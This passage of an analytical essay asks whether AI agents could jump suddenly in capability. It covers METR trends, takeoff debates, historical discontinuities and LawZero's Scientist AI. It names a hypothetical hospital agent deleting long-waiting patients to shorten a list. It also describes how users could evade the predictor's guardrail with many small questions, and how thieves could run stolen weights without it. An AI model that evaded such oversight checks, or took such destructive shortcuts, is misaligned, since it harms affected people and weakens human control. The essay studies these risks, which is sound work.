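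METR's tasks are mostly in software, with success criteria that a program can check. On work that requires judgement the picture is less impressive. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff did not find a single one useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

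*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. Naam finds that the gap is growing.

### Two broader measures

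The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, most of them not specifically about agents, into one scale. In December 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until early 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. The pace picked up around the time laboratories began investing heavily in reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That gap is about four months of progress at the rate since 2024.

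Progress may have accelerated a second time. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The assessment drew on internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

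In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user suggests that scores on the same chart jumped with Mythos, a new line of larger models at Anthropic, and then grew 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump alone would not fit the data. With so few models on the chart, it is hard to tell whether there was a jump as well as a steeper slope. If there was, it probably came from the model's larger size, which would make it a jump in the predictor.

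The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work. It gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a paid professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

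The speed-up is smaller than it looks in percentage points. The success rate rose by about 18 points in eleven months and then by another 20 in two, but percentages almost always climb fastest in the middle of the scale. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about tenfold between October 2025 and September 2026, and then by a factor of 2.6 in two months, which would have taken four and a half months at the earlier rate. Part of the last increase also comes from comparing Opus with Fable, a more powerful line of models.

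### A steeper slope, and a score for the 2023 warning

Together, these measures show that agents began improving faster in 2024 or 2025, and that the pace may have changed again in 2026, but they don't show a jump in the general level of agents. At one doubling every seven months, GPT-4's five minutes would have grown to about six and a half hours by November 2026. The actual figure is about 40 hours, six times that, so agents are roughly a year and a half ahead of the old trend, a lead they gained over many releases.

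Performance did jump on narrower tests. InstructGPT improved sharply at following instructions, and R1-Zero made a smaller jump in competition mathematics. Both jumps took a small fraction of the original training compute, but neither made the model an agent that could work for a day.

*The Agency Overhang* presented a transition within weeks or months as a risk, not the most likely outcome, so one slow transition does not refute it. But a forecast of that speed would have been wrong. Getting from five-minute tasks to tasks that take a working week took 44 months, and more than two years even when counted from the first reasoning models. The kinds of work the post was about, such as running a research programme, are still only partly within reach. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects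 lasting several weeks. METR (2026) found a later version, Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could automate AI research entirely.

The post's other warning, that people might underestimate the speed, has held up better. In January 2026 Cotra's median prediction for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 was halfway to the median within weeks, and by November the best models had reached about 40 hours.

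### The predictors improved too

Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra is not a clean test of adding a planner to a fixed predictor, because Astra is also a far better predictor. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it must answer at once, without written reasoning. Before Astra, the paper's authors had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes only by 2028. Astra answering at once seems to manage longer tasks than GPT-4 could with tools and unlimited reasoning, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ from METR's. With reasoning and tools, Astra's horizon is 60 to 160 times longer than when it answers at once. That factor overstates what an added planner would contribute, because Astra's developers trained it to depend on reasoning and tools.

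The predictor and the agent are also no longer clearly separate. Reinforcement learning changes the same network that makes the predictions, and it can improve both the model's reasoning and the answers it gives without reasoning first. Most of these agents have no separate planner. They write out a plan and follow it, having learned from text in which people did the same. A video model has no written examples of planning to learn from, so adding a planner to one could have quite different results.

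Another confound is that AI may be speeding up its own development. According to Mowshowitz, METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI systems doing AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that some of the faster progress came from reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find. If better agents speed up research, which then produces better predictors and in turn better agents, progress would accelerate even without an overhang.

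A cleaner experiment would give the original GPT-4 predictor the training methods and tools of 2026 and then measure its time horizon. A horizon of several hours would suggest that most of the ability was there in 2023 and nobody knew how to use it, while one under an hour would suggest that most of the improvement since then came from better predictors. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a small version of this experiment, but it covers only problems that a model can solve in a single response and whose answers a program can check.

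## What decides whether the gap closes suddenly or gradually

Agents built on language models went from five-minute tasks to tasks that take a working week in 44 months, without one large jump. How quickly agents built on other predictors would improve depends on how large the gap is between prediction and action, how long developers need to close it, and how much predictive ability carries over to action.

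### A model of the gap

Let P be the level of the best predictors, A the level of the best agents, and s the share of predictive ability that can serve to choose actions. Agents can then rise as far as s × P. If closing the gap takes T years and prediction improves by p units a year in the meantime, agents gain

s × (P + pT) − A

The units are imaginary, since nobody has a common scale for prediction and action, but the arithmetic shows how the three quantities interact.

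Suppose predictive ability rises by 1 unit a year and agents' ability by 0.5, so that after four years they stand at 4 and 2. Researchers then start working out how to let agents make full use of the predictors. If that takes three months, prediction reaches 4.25 and agents catch up with it, gaining 2.25 units that would have taken four and a half years at their old rate. If it takes two years, prediction reaches 6 and agents gain 4 units, which averages 2 units a year, four times their old rate, without a sudden jump.

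Now suppose that only half of predictive ability carries over. After three months, agents can reach half of 4.25, or 2.125. They gain 0.125 units, the same as they would have gained anyway. Halving the share removes the jump because the agents were already using all the predictive ability that carries over.

| Share that carries over | Gain if closing takes three months | Gain if closing takes two years |
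|---|---|---|
| All | 2.25 units (4.5 years of earlier progress) | 4 units (four times the old rate) |
| Three-quarters | 1.19 units (2.4 years) | 2.5 units (2.5 times the old rate) |
| Half | 0.125 units (3 months) | 1 unit (the old rate) |

This assumes that the agents' first 2 units came from the predictors. If they came from somewhere else, such as hand-written rules, half of the untapped ability might still carry over. Agents would then gain 1.125 units in three months, as much as they previously gained in 2.25 years. Estimating a jump therefore requires knowing which part of the predictors' knowledge agents already use, as well as how much they could use.

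### Why developers might use up a gap early

In the example, the gap grows for four years before anyone closes it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, argues in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* that this is unlikely to happen with anything valuable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, went through the essay point by point and then debated it with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

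Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will have almost as much effect on the world. If it pays to raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, it would have paid six months earlier to raise half as much for one that could merely transform it. If some feature makes AI far more useful, developers will add it as early as they can, even if the first versions are slow or expensive. Christiano also expects the fastest improvements in areas where people have spent little, because an industry that has invested trillions of dollars should have few cheap improvements left to find.

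In the model, this means that the gap stops growing. Suppose everything carries over, and developers close the gap at a speed proportional to its size. If g is the gap and τ is the time they would need to close it at their current speed with prediction standing still, the gap changes each year by

p − g / τ

and settles at g = p × τ. With prediction rising 1 unit a year, a gap that takes three months to close settles at a quarter of a unit, and one that takes two years settles at 2 units. A gap that is quick to close therefore stays small, and a large gap is a sign that closing it is slow. To get a jump, closing has to be slow while the gap builds up and then become fast.

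### Parts that work only when complete

Yudkowsky's reply gives one reason why progress could be sudden. An earlier system may have 19 of the 20 critical insights but less than 95% of the ability. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane weren't aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of the speed. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a statement of this view that describes "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

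Nuclear reactors are Yudkowsky's clearest example. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, less than 0.01% of them are left after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001 times as large, their number grows about 22,000-fold. An hour before the first self-sustaining reactor, there was an almost self-sustaining one, which was of little use as a source of power.

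Yudkowsky also points to chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery that people have but have not travelled even a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas developers work directly on making AI useful. Yudkowsky still takes the example to show that a small change in design can bring ability in many fields at once.

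If Christiano's argument holds for planners, companies will attach clumsy planners to mediocre predictors as soon as the result is useful for anything, and then improve both. Christiano expects AI's impact to double in about a year, rather than in weeks, around the point where AI matches human output. If Yudkowsky's argument holds instead, these combinations could achieve little for years because they lack, say, a workable memory, and then improve steeply when somebody supplies it.

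The history of language agents since AutoGPT looks more like Christiano's prediction. But Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that large stacks of transformers (the type of network behind language models) were somewhat more likely to improve smoothly, and that MuZero was different. MuZero plans by searching in a model it has learned, so it is the kind of combination of planner and predictor that this report considers.

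Experiments with such systems give evidence for both sudden and gradual gains. When Hamrick and colleagues removed parts of MuZero's search, its score fell in stages, so an incomplete planner still helped. In the RoboJEPA tests, models could push an object only after a great deal of training. But less trained models managed simpler movements, so a developer would have had partial results to build on.

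Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less than their debate suggests. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* traces the disagreement to whether the early gains will come from existing systems that keep improving or from new systems that improve much more steeply. A planner that uses a video model could be far behind language agents today and still overtake them later. Whether that would look sudden depends on whether people were already putting the planner to practical use before then.

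### Large jumps in the history of technology

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, including the height of buildings and the firing rate of guns. AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts mostly picked trends that somebody suspected of jumping, and it offered payment for suggestions. Because the sample was far from random, any frequencies of jumps from the study are upper limits for technology in general.

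Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, and five more clearly put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. Another 48 events departed from a trend by at least ten years, but the trend was too noisy or too short for that to mean much. About 32% of the trends had at least one of the large, clear jumps, and these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year.

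| Event | Change | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The *Great Eastern*, 1858 | A ship about five times as heavy as any before | One engineer's ambition |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Shells reached 25 miles up instead of about 1 | Demand for a weapon to frighten a city |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | About four times the speed of the fastest liner | Aircraft finally had the range |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, up from 2 | New physics, a critical mass and a huge project |
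| Intercontinental missile, late 1950s | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of 14 hours | Only a very fast missile can fly that far |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Worked at over 90 kelvin, up from about 30 | A new class of materials |

The Atlantic flight is the closest to a capability overhang. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed the fastest liners reached in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend. Aircraft took another 16 years to gain the range to fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. They had become much faster by then, so the Atlantic speed record jumped in a single day. Planners could similarly need predictive accuracy to reach a threshold. But anyone who followed aircraft speeds saw steady progress, and people had found other uses for aircraft long before 1919.

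Many of the jumps were in things that few people were paying to improve. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was a poor weapon. The first Atlantic telegraph, another of the ten events, took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Trends in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps of any kind, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. This fits Christiano's view, which is about things that developers are trying hard to improve. Nuclear weapons fit Yudkowsky's view, although Grace notes that they weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

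Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace made this comparison quickly and recommends checking it. The simple model also produces both changes together. If everything carries over and the gap closes in three months, agents jump and then improve at the same rate as prediction, which is twice their old rate.

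The study included two trends in AI, image recognition and chess, and found no substantial jump in either. Its threshold for a substantial jump was ten years of progress. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, which covers ratings from 1984 to 2018, the most notable departure from the trend was a jump in 2008 worth four years of progress. A jump worth three or four years of AI progress would matter a great deal for safety, but the study's results don't show how common jumps of that size are.

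### Compute overhang after a pause

A similar dispute concerns proposals to pause the training of larger AI models. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, so developers could train a much larger model as soon as the pause ended. The unused computing power corresponds to the predictor, and permission to train corresponds to the planner.

This worry has some basis. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) examines five areas of computing, including chess, and finds that progress in them has depended on exponential growth in computing power. A pause on training also wouldn't stop companies from buying chips to run the models they already have. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for a view associated with OpenAI, that the safest course may be to reach powerful AI soon but in small steps. A pause that ended all at once would replace several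 of those small steps with a large one.

The size of the jump after a pause depends on what accumulates during it. Suppose the computing power used for the largest models grows fourfold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.5 and higher spending the rest. If companies keep buying all the chips they would have bought during a two-year pause, the first model after it uses 16 times as much computing power as the last one before, which is two years of growth at once. If chips improve but spending stays the same, the factor is 2.25, or about seven months of growth.

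Several things could make the jump smaller. Chip makers may invest less if they expect fewer orders, and researchers learn to train large models partly by training them. A government could also raise the permitted size in stages. Even the full factor of 16 only takes developers to where they would have been without the pause, though they lose the time they would have spent studying the models in between.

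### Modern chess programs on old computers

Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (August 2020) directly measured how much unused ability old hardware had in chess. Hippke slowed down Stockfish 8 until it played no better than Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, but Stockfish needed only about the speed of a 1994 desktop computer to match him.

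Hippke repeated the work a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, counting the positions that Stockfish could search on real machines instead of using general speed ratings. The new estimate, which Hippke considers more accurate, is that Stockfish would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary computer from 1997. Programs of the time didn't reach that level on home computers until about 2006, so better software could have brought it to them about nine years earlier.

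The overhang in computer chess never closed suddenly, because programmers improved their software a little every year. Ratings rose smoothly, and Hippke thinks that even the small jump in 2008 came from a quirk of one rating list. If Stockfish had appeared in 1997, when the overhang already existed, computer chess would have made a large jump.

Stockfish probably couldn't have been developed in 1997, because its developers test each change by playing thousands of fast games, which would have been slow and expensive on the computers of the time. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing experiment on how much software progress consists of adapting to larger machines.

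Hippke responded with the reverse test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, but good home computers became only about eight times faster in those years. Faster hardware explained 30% to 50% of the progress and better software explained the rest, though the split changes with the number of years between versions. If the same were true of AI, a pause that let chips improve but stopped work on algorithms would store up less than half the usual progress.

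Extra hardware also helps a program less when it already has plenty. Halving the number of positions searched per move from 17.5 million lowered Stockfish 8's rating by only 14 Elo points, while halving it from 8,500 lowered the rating by 335. A developer coming out of a pause could gain a lot or very little, depending on where its models are on this curve of diminishing returns.

Chess may overstate the overhang for today's AI. Neural-network chess programs lost more strength on slow machines than Stockfish 8 did, and some networks couldn't run on old computers at all. Predictors are similarly limited. Although a chip can run any program that fits in its memory, a video model trained without actions may not contain what a planner needs.

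### What would make closure sudden

Christiano thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse or are unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. A ban or taboo on agents would work the same way. Suppose developers normally close the gap at a pace that keeps it at a quarter of a unit, and a ban then freezes agents for four years while prediction keeps improving. The gap grows to 4.25 units. If the ban ends overnight and the old pace returns, agents gain about 2.8 units in the first three months, compared with 1 unit a year before the ban. The old pace might not return at once, since engineers would be out of practice and their planners would not fit the new predictors. Lifting the ban one use at a time would also spread out the gain.

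If a developer works in secret, everyone else could see a sudden jump. In the two-year version of the first example, the developer's own agents rise steadily from 2 to 6 while everyone else's rise from 2 to 3. On release, the public sees a jump of 3 units, equal to six years of progress at the earlier rate. After only six months of secrecy, the jump would be 0.75 units, or a year and a half of progress. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which combined ideas scattered around the field and astonished the specialists. But a company that keeps a valuable agent secret for two years gives up two years of sales, and a competitor may release one first.

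If a company releases the weights of a strong predictor, many more people can look for the missing parts. They can also retrain the network on what a planner finds, which provides much of a planner's benefit and isn't possible for outsiders who can only use the model through a website. Progress that depended on an unusual idea could then come within weeks. But the company will usually have had the predictor for longer and will have tried the obvious additions. Open weights are therefore more likely to suddenly increase the number of groups with capable agents than the ability of the best agents.

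The largest jump would come from a planner that works across many tasks without new data for each. Suppose there are twenty kinds of work, and fitting a planner to any one of them raises agents' capability at it by 2.25 units. If developers fit a planner to one kind of work every three months, average capability across the twenty rises by 0.45 units a year, slightly less than the old rate of progress. If one planner works for all twenty, the average rises by 2.25 units at once. Grace similarly suspects that jumps in narrow trends average out in broad ones, but isn't sure.

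Planners for robots have so far transferred less widely than language agents. V-JEPA 2 needed people to photograph each goal and adjust the camera, and the world model that Alrasheed's team tested did not help with new objects or movements. Language agents transfer more widely because many kinds of work already take place in text and code, and one set of tools gives access to all of them. A robot planner would need an equally general way to specify goals and actions before one improvement could raise its performance on most tasks at once.

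## Whether building non-agentic world models first makes the jump larger

Some researchers favour building powerful predictors first, and agents later or never, because a system without goals seems safer than one with them. The worry is that this plan would also make a later jump in capability larger. The gap between how well AI systems predict and how well they act can grow large only if something keeps developers from closing it, and the plan would do that by delaying work on agents.

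### Two posts with opposite advice

*The Agency Overhang* and Larks's post on planning overhangs both assume that language models are far ahead of the agents built on them, and that the danger comes when the gap closes. Both also favor slowing down the predictors, so they disagree only about agents.

Larks expects people to build agents whatever anyone advises, because machine-learning researchers love making things. Each year that agents are delayed gives them better forecasters and planners to consult. Larks suggests that one possible conclusion is to speed up the development of agents as much as possible and slow down the development of these tools.

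Larks is wary of some safety research for the same reason. Suppose people plan at level 10 on some scale, the best tool plans at level 8, and an early agent on its own plans at level 3. Research that makes the tool more reliable and raises it to 10 doesn't help people, who already plan at that level, but an agent that consults the tool goes from 8 to 10. Only improvements beyond 10 help both people and the agent.

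*The Agency Overhang* opposes rushing to build agents. It argues that GPT-4 was already so capable in 2023 that making it more agentic was dangerous, so closing the gap early would only bring the danger forward. It calls for companies to stop training more powerful language models and study the existing ones. Researchers would then experiment with agents built on GPT-3, moving to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only once they could show that they understood how goals form in the weaker systems.

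The posts give opposite advice because they also differ on whether anyone can hold agents back and on how much harm would follow if today's gap closed tomorrow. Someone who thinks agents are inevitable and today's gap is survivable should want to close it now, while someone who thinks the gap is already too large should want to keep it from growing and develop agents slowly.

Since then, nobody has paused, and companies have built agents as fast as they could, so half of what Larks advised happened anyway. AutoGPT's failures suggest that *The Agency Overhang* overrated the danger of GPT-4, and agents then improved without one large jump, as Larks would have hoped. But we cannot say how much building agents early contributed to this smooth progress, because we have no comparison case in which companies built only predictors until 2026.

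### Why tools turn into agents

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents will outcompete tool AIs commercially. A tool AI only gives information or advice and a person decides what to do with it, while an agent acts without waiting for the person. Branwen also argued that agents will become better at prediction itself.

Suppose a purchasing tool recommends one order per second and a manager takes five minutes to check each. The manager can check 96 orders in an eight-hour day, while software with permission to place the orders itself could place 28,800. A company that keeps the manager is at a disadvantage unless its competitors lose more money to their software's mistakes than it loses to the delay.

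In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) see the same pressure between companies and countries, and expect it to select for more autonomous AI systems.

This incentive makes it likely that somebody will turn a strong predictor into an agent. But by Christiano's argument, it also keeps the gap small, because owners will remove the manager as soon as the software is barely good enough. A prediction-first plan would make the jump larger only if somebody held a strong predictor and resisted the incentive for years. A company would find that hard, though a charity might manage it.

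### LawZero's Scientist AI

The main current plan of this kind comes from LawZero, a non-profit. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero wants to build what it calls a Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it.

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues divides agency into intelligence, goals, and affordances, which are the ways a system can act. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, give the example of a weighing scale, whose only affordance is to display a weight. A chess program has a goal, which is to win. The Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with no goals and very few affordances.

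Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. For "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05. LawZero plans to train it on text rewritten to separate claims from facts. For example, the Predictor would learn as a fact that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth, and would have to estimate separately whether his claim, which is false, was right. LawZero hopes that a system which explains what people write, instead of continuing it, will not pick up their goals.

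The other safeguard is that training never rewards a prediction for its effects. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose his own match, then makes the prediction come true by playing badly. If developers scored a predictor on events that its forecasts had influenced, they would reward it for making those forecasts come true. LawZero would score the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of data. Events after release cannot affect the training under way, and developers cannot use them to choose between two saved versions. Those events may still enter the data for a later model as ordinary records. Users can still ask what a given answer would cause.

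Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prove that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system by accident. Their theorem is

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Some share of randomly initialised Predictors with about the same training error will be dangerous. R is the largest this share gets at any level of error, and C is the most that training can multiply it. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a billion.

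Nobody can calculate C or R directly, so we have to rely on arguments that they are small. The main argument is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users requires it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper offers this number only as an illustration. A single misconception about how people become dependent on a chatbot could cause thousands of these errors together, and R would then depend on how common that misconception is.

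The proof addresses hidden goals inside the Predictor, but not misuse or the safety of agents that people build by adding a scaffold to the Predictor. Even a strong proof that the Predictor won't become an agent by itself doesn't limit how capable an agent its owner, or a thief, could build from it.

LawZero also intends to go beyond prediction. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) lists agentic extensions as a current research direction, and Bengio writes in *Introducing LawZero* that he wants to explore how to design safe agents on this foundation.

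### How someone could turn it into an agent

The 2025 paper describes the conversion itself. A user repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, has other software carry out the answer, and adds the resulting observations to the next question. The user could also skip the imaginary agent and choose the action a with the highest value of

Q(goal | observations so far, do(a))

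where Q is the Predictor's estimate and do(a) is an imposed action, as in the hospital example.

A video model needs new training before it can answer such a question. The Scientist AI would be able to take it from the start, because its safety check requires predicting what would happen if the system released an answer. It would also accept goals in words, whereas the V-JEPA 2 robots needed photographs, and a text file of past observations could serve as memory. A well-calibrated predictor would also overrate fewer plans, so a planner would have fewer such errors to exploit. If the design works, it will therefore meet one of the four conditions for an overhang unusually well, because its knowledge could be used to choose actions.

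The safety check, or guardrail, is meant to stop this. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the odds of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. If the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 3% with it, releasing the answer would roughly triple the odds. A system set to block any answer that at least doubles the odds would withhold this one.

A patient user could try to get round this check with many small questions. If each of 100 answers multiplies the odds of harm by 1.05, each one passes, but together they multiply the odds by about 130 and raise the chance of harm from 1% to 57%. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues treats the safety of a whole sequence of answers as an extra assumption that developers have to verify, and suggests a risk budget that a series of answers would use up. Such a budget works only if the system can identify which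 questions belong together, which would be difficult if a user spread them across fifty accounts.

LawZero's system is still mostly a design, so it has not yet created a large overhang. The 2026 paper lists what rewriting the training text must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it, and its arguments for accuracy hold in the limit of ample data and computing power.

### Whether the predictor can protect against its own misuse

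The strongest argument for building the predictor first is that it could screen other AI systems. An agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance that it breaks any plausible reading of the safety rules, and ordinary software blocks the action if the chance is too high. According to the 2025 paper, the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If agents will be built anyway, that is a reason to develop prediction ahead of them. This lead would make screening reliable, but it could also contribute to a sudden jump in capability if someone added a planner to the predictor.

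Screening works only on agents whose owners leave it switched on. Because the guardrail is separate code, anyone who steals the Predictor's weights, or downloads them after an open release, can run them without it. The original owners would still have their copy and could use it to check their own agents and examine suspicious software, which would give them some defense against a thief's agent. Commercial pressure is more likely to loosen the check than to remove it. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, with false alarms on 1% of them, would be stopped by mistake ten times a day, and the quickest remedy is to raise the threshold for stopping it.

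Restricting access would deal with the problem earlier. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Scientist AI could be misused and that access to it will need to be restricted and regulated. They think it might be enough to let the public ask only about facts, and not about how agents would behave. That would block the first method of conversion, which uses questions like "What would an expert chemist do in my position?" Questions used in the second method don't mention an agent, so a filter for harmful questions would have to catch them.

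The ban on questions about agents would also be expensive, because businesses would pay for a predictor largely to forecast what customers and competitors will do. A company selling access would therefore soon want exceptions. LawZero has no shareholders to press for them. But access restrictions fail if someone steals the weights, and an open release ends them permanently, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

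A more hopeful argument is that an agent built on a good world model would understand what people want before it had much power. If a hospital told an agent with a poor model to shorten its waiting list, the agent might delete the patients who have waited longest from the list. A good predictor would predict that the managers would be horrified, so a careful developer could have the planner reject the idea before it had access to any records.

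The developer still has to make the planner use that information. LawZero stresses that its Predictor can estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle without being motivated to follow it. A planner that searches for the highest predicted approval would also choose actions whose approval the predictor overestimates. A thief could use an agent with the same understanding to carry out the theft and deceive the victims more easily. An open release would therefore reduce accidents among careless users but also give malicious users a better tool. Commercial pressure encourages developers to build agents that do what customers mean, because customers pay for that, but it does less for affected people who aren't customers.

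### What a general agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, address the converse question of whether agents can become capable without learning to predict their environment. They prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if nobody trained it to predict anything.

The theorem assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states and rules that never change. The agent sees the current state completely, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem also assumes that, for every such goal, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. It makes no assumption about how the agent works inside.

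Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens 70% of the time, the formula gives these limits:

| Subgoals (n) | Success compared with the best possible agent | Largest error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
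| 11 | At least 90% | 22 percentage points |
| 101 | At least 90% | 7 |
| 101 | At least 50% | 9 |
| 1,001 | At least 10% | 6 |

An agent with long enough goals therefore needs an accurate model even if it usually does much worse than the best possible agent.

The proof extracts the world model from the agent by giving it either-or goals. Suppose a vending machine delivers on 70% of presses. An observer doesn't know this, but a robot has learned to use the machine. The observer tells the robot to press the button ten times and get either at most r deliveries or more than r. Before pressing, the robot turns left if it is aiming for "at most r" and right if it is aiming for "more than r".

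When r is 6, "more than six" succeeds 65% of the time, so a perfect robot turns right. When r is 7, "at most seven" succeeds 62% of the time, so it turns left. From this switch, the observer can work out that the machine delivers on between 65% and 74% of presses. With 100 presses, the range would shrink to about one percentage point. The observer needs only the robot's choices. Repeating the procedure for every state and action gives the whole model.

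Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but it still recovered models with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent that can only achieve goals one step away needs much less knowledge. A second theorem shows that even if it is perfect at those goals, its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities. Long-range agents may also not know how often rare events happen. For an event that happens once in a thousand times, the first theorem allows an agent with 101 subgoals and at least 90% of the best possible success to have an error of about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the true probability.

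The result still allows world models to advance far ahead of agents, because a general agent needs a good model but people can build a good model without building an agent. The 2025 Scientist AI paper points out that the rules of Go fit on one page of code, while strong play takes a large neural network. The rules gave researchers a perfect world model of Go from the start, but they still needed decades to build a program that could beat the best players.

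The theorem does weaken the case for speeding up agents while slowing down tools. Speeding up development of general agents also speeds up development of the predictive models inside them. The either-or method could in principle extract those models, so Larks's two recommendations partly work against each other. Following both would still keep the gap small, because the model and the agent would be developed together.

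Strictly, all of this applies only to the simple environments in the proof. A negotiator, for example, cannot see the other side's limits, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about such hidden facts. They also note that an agent's choices can encode a model that the agent doesn't use for planning.

### Whether good prediction already needs agency

Branwen's second claim was that agents will predict better, because the skills they use to choose actions also help them choose what to read, which experiment to run and how long to think. If that is right, a system that never acts will fall behind agents in prediction. The prediction-first plan would then fail because its systems would be uncompetitive, and the feared jump in capability from adding a planner would be small.

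The hospital example supports part of this. Without records of severity, the hospital could learn the drug's effect only by assigning the drug at random, which is an action.

Bengio and colleagues reply in their 2026 paper that the system as a whole can act while the Predictor does not. Separate code can search databases or run programs and give the results to the Predictor as new information. If a learned component chooses the searches, developers should reward it for making the current answer more accurate and never for its effects on the world. The 2025 paper adds a network that proposes experiments likely to distinguish between competing theories. People would then carry out the experiments.

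A network that picks experiments is already a planner with a narrow objective. Someone who steals it only has to change the objective, which makes conversion easier. But part of the planner has been in use from the start, so less ability remains untapped.

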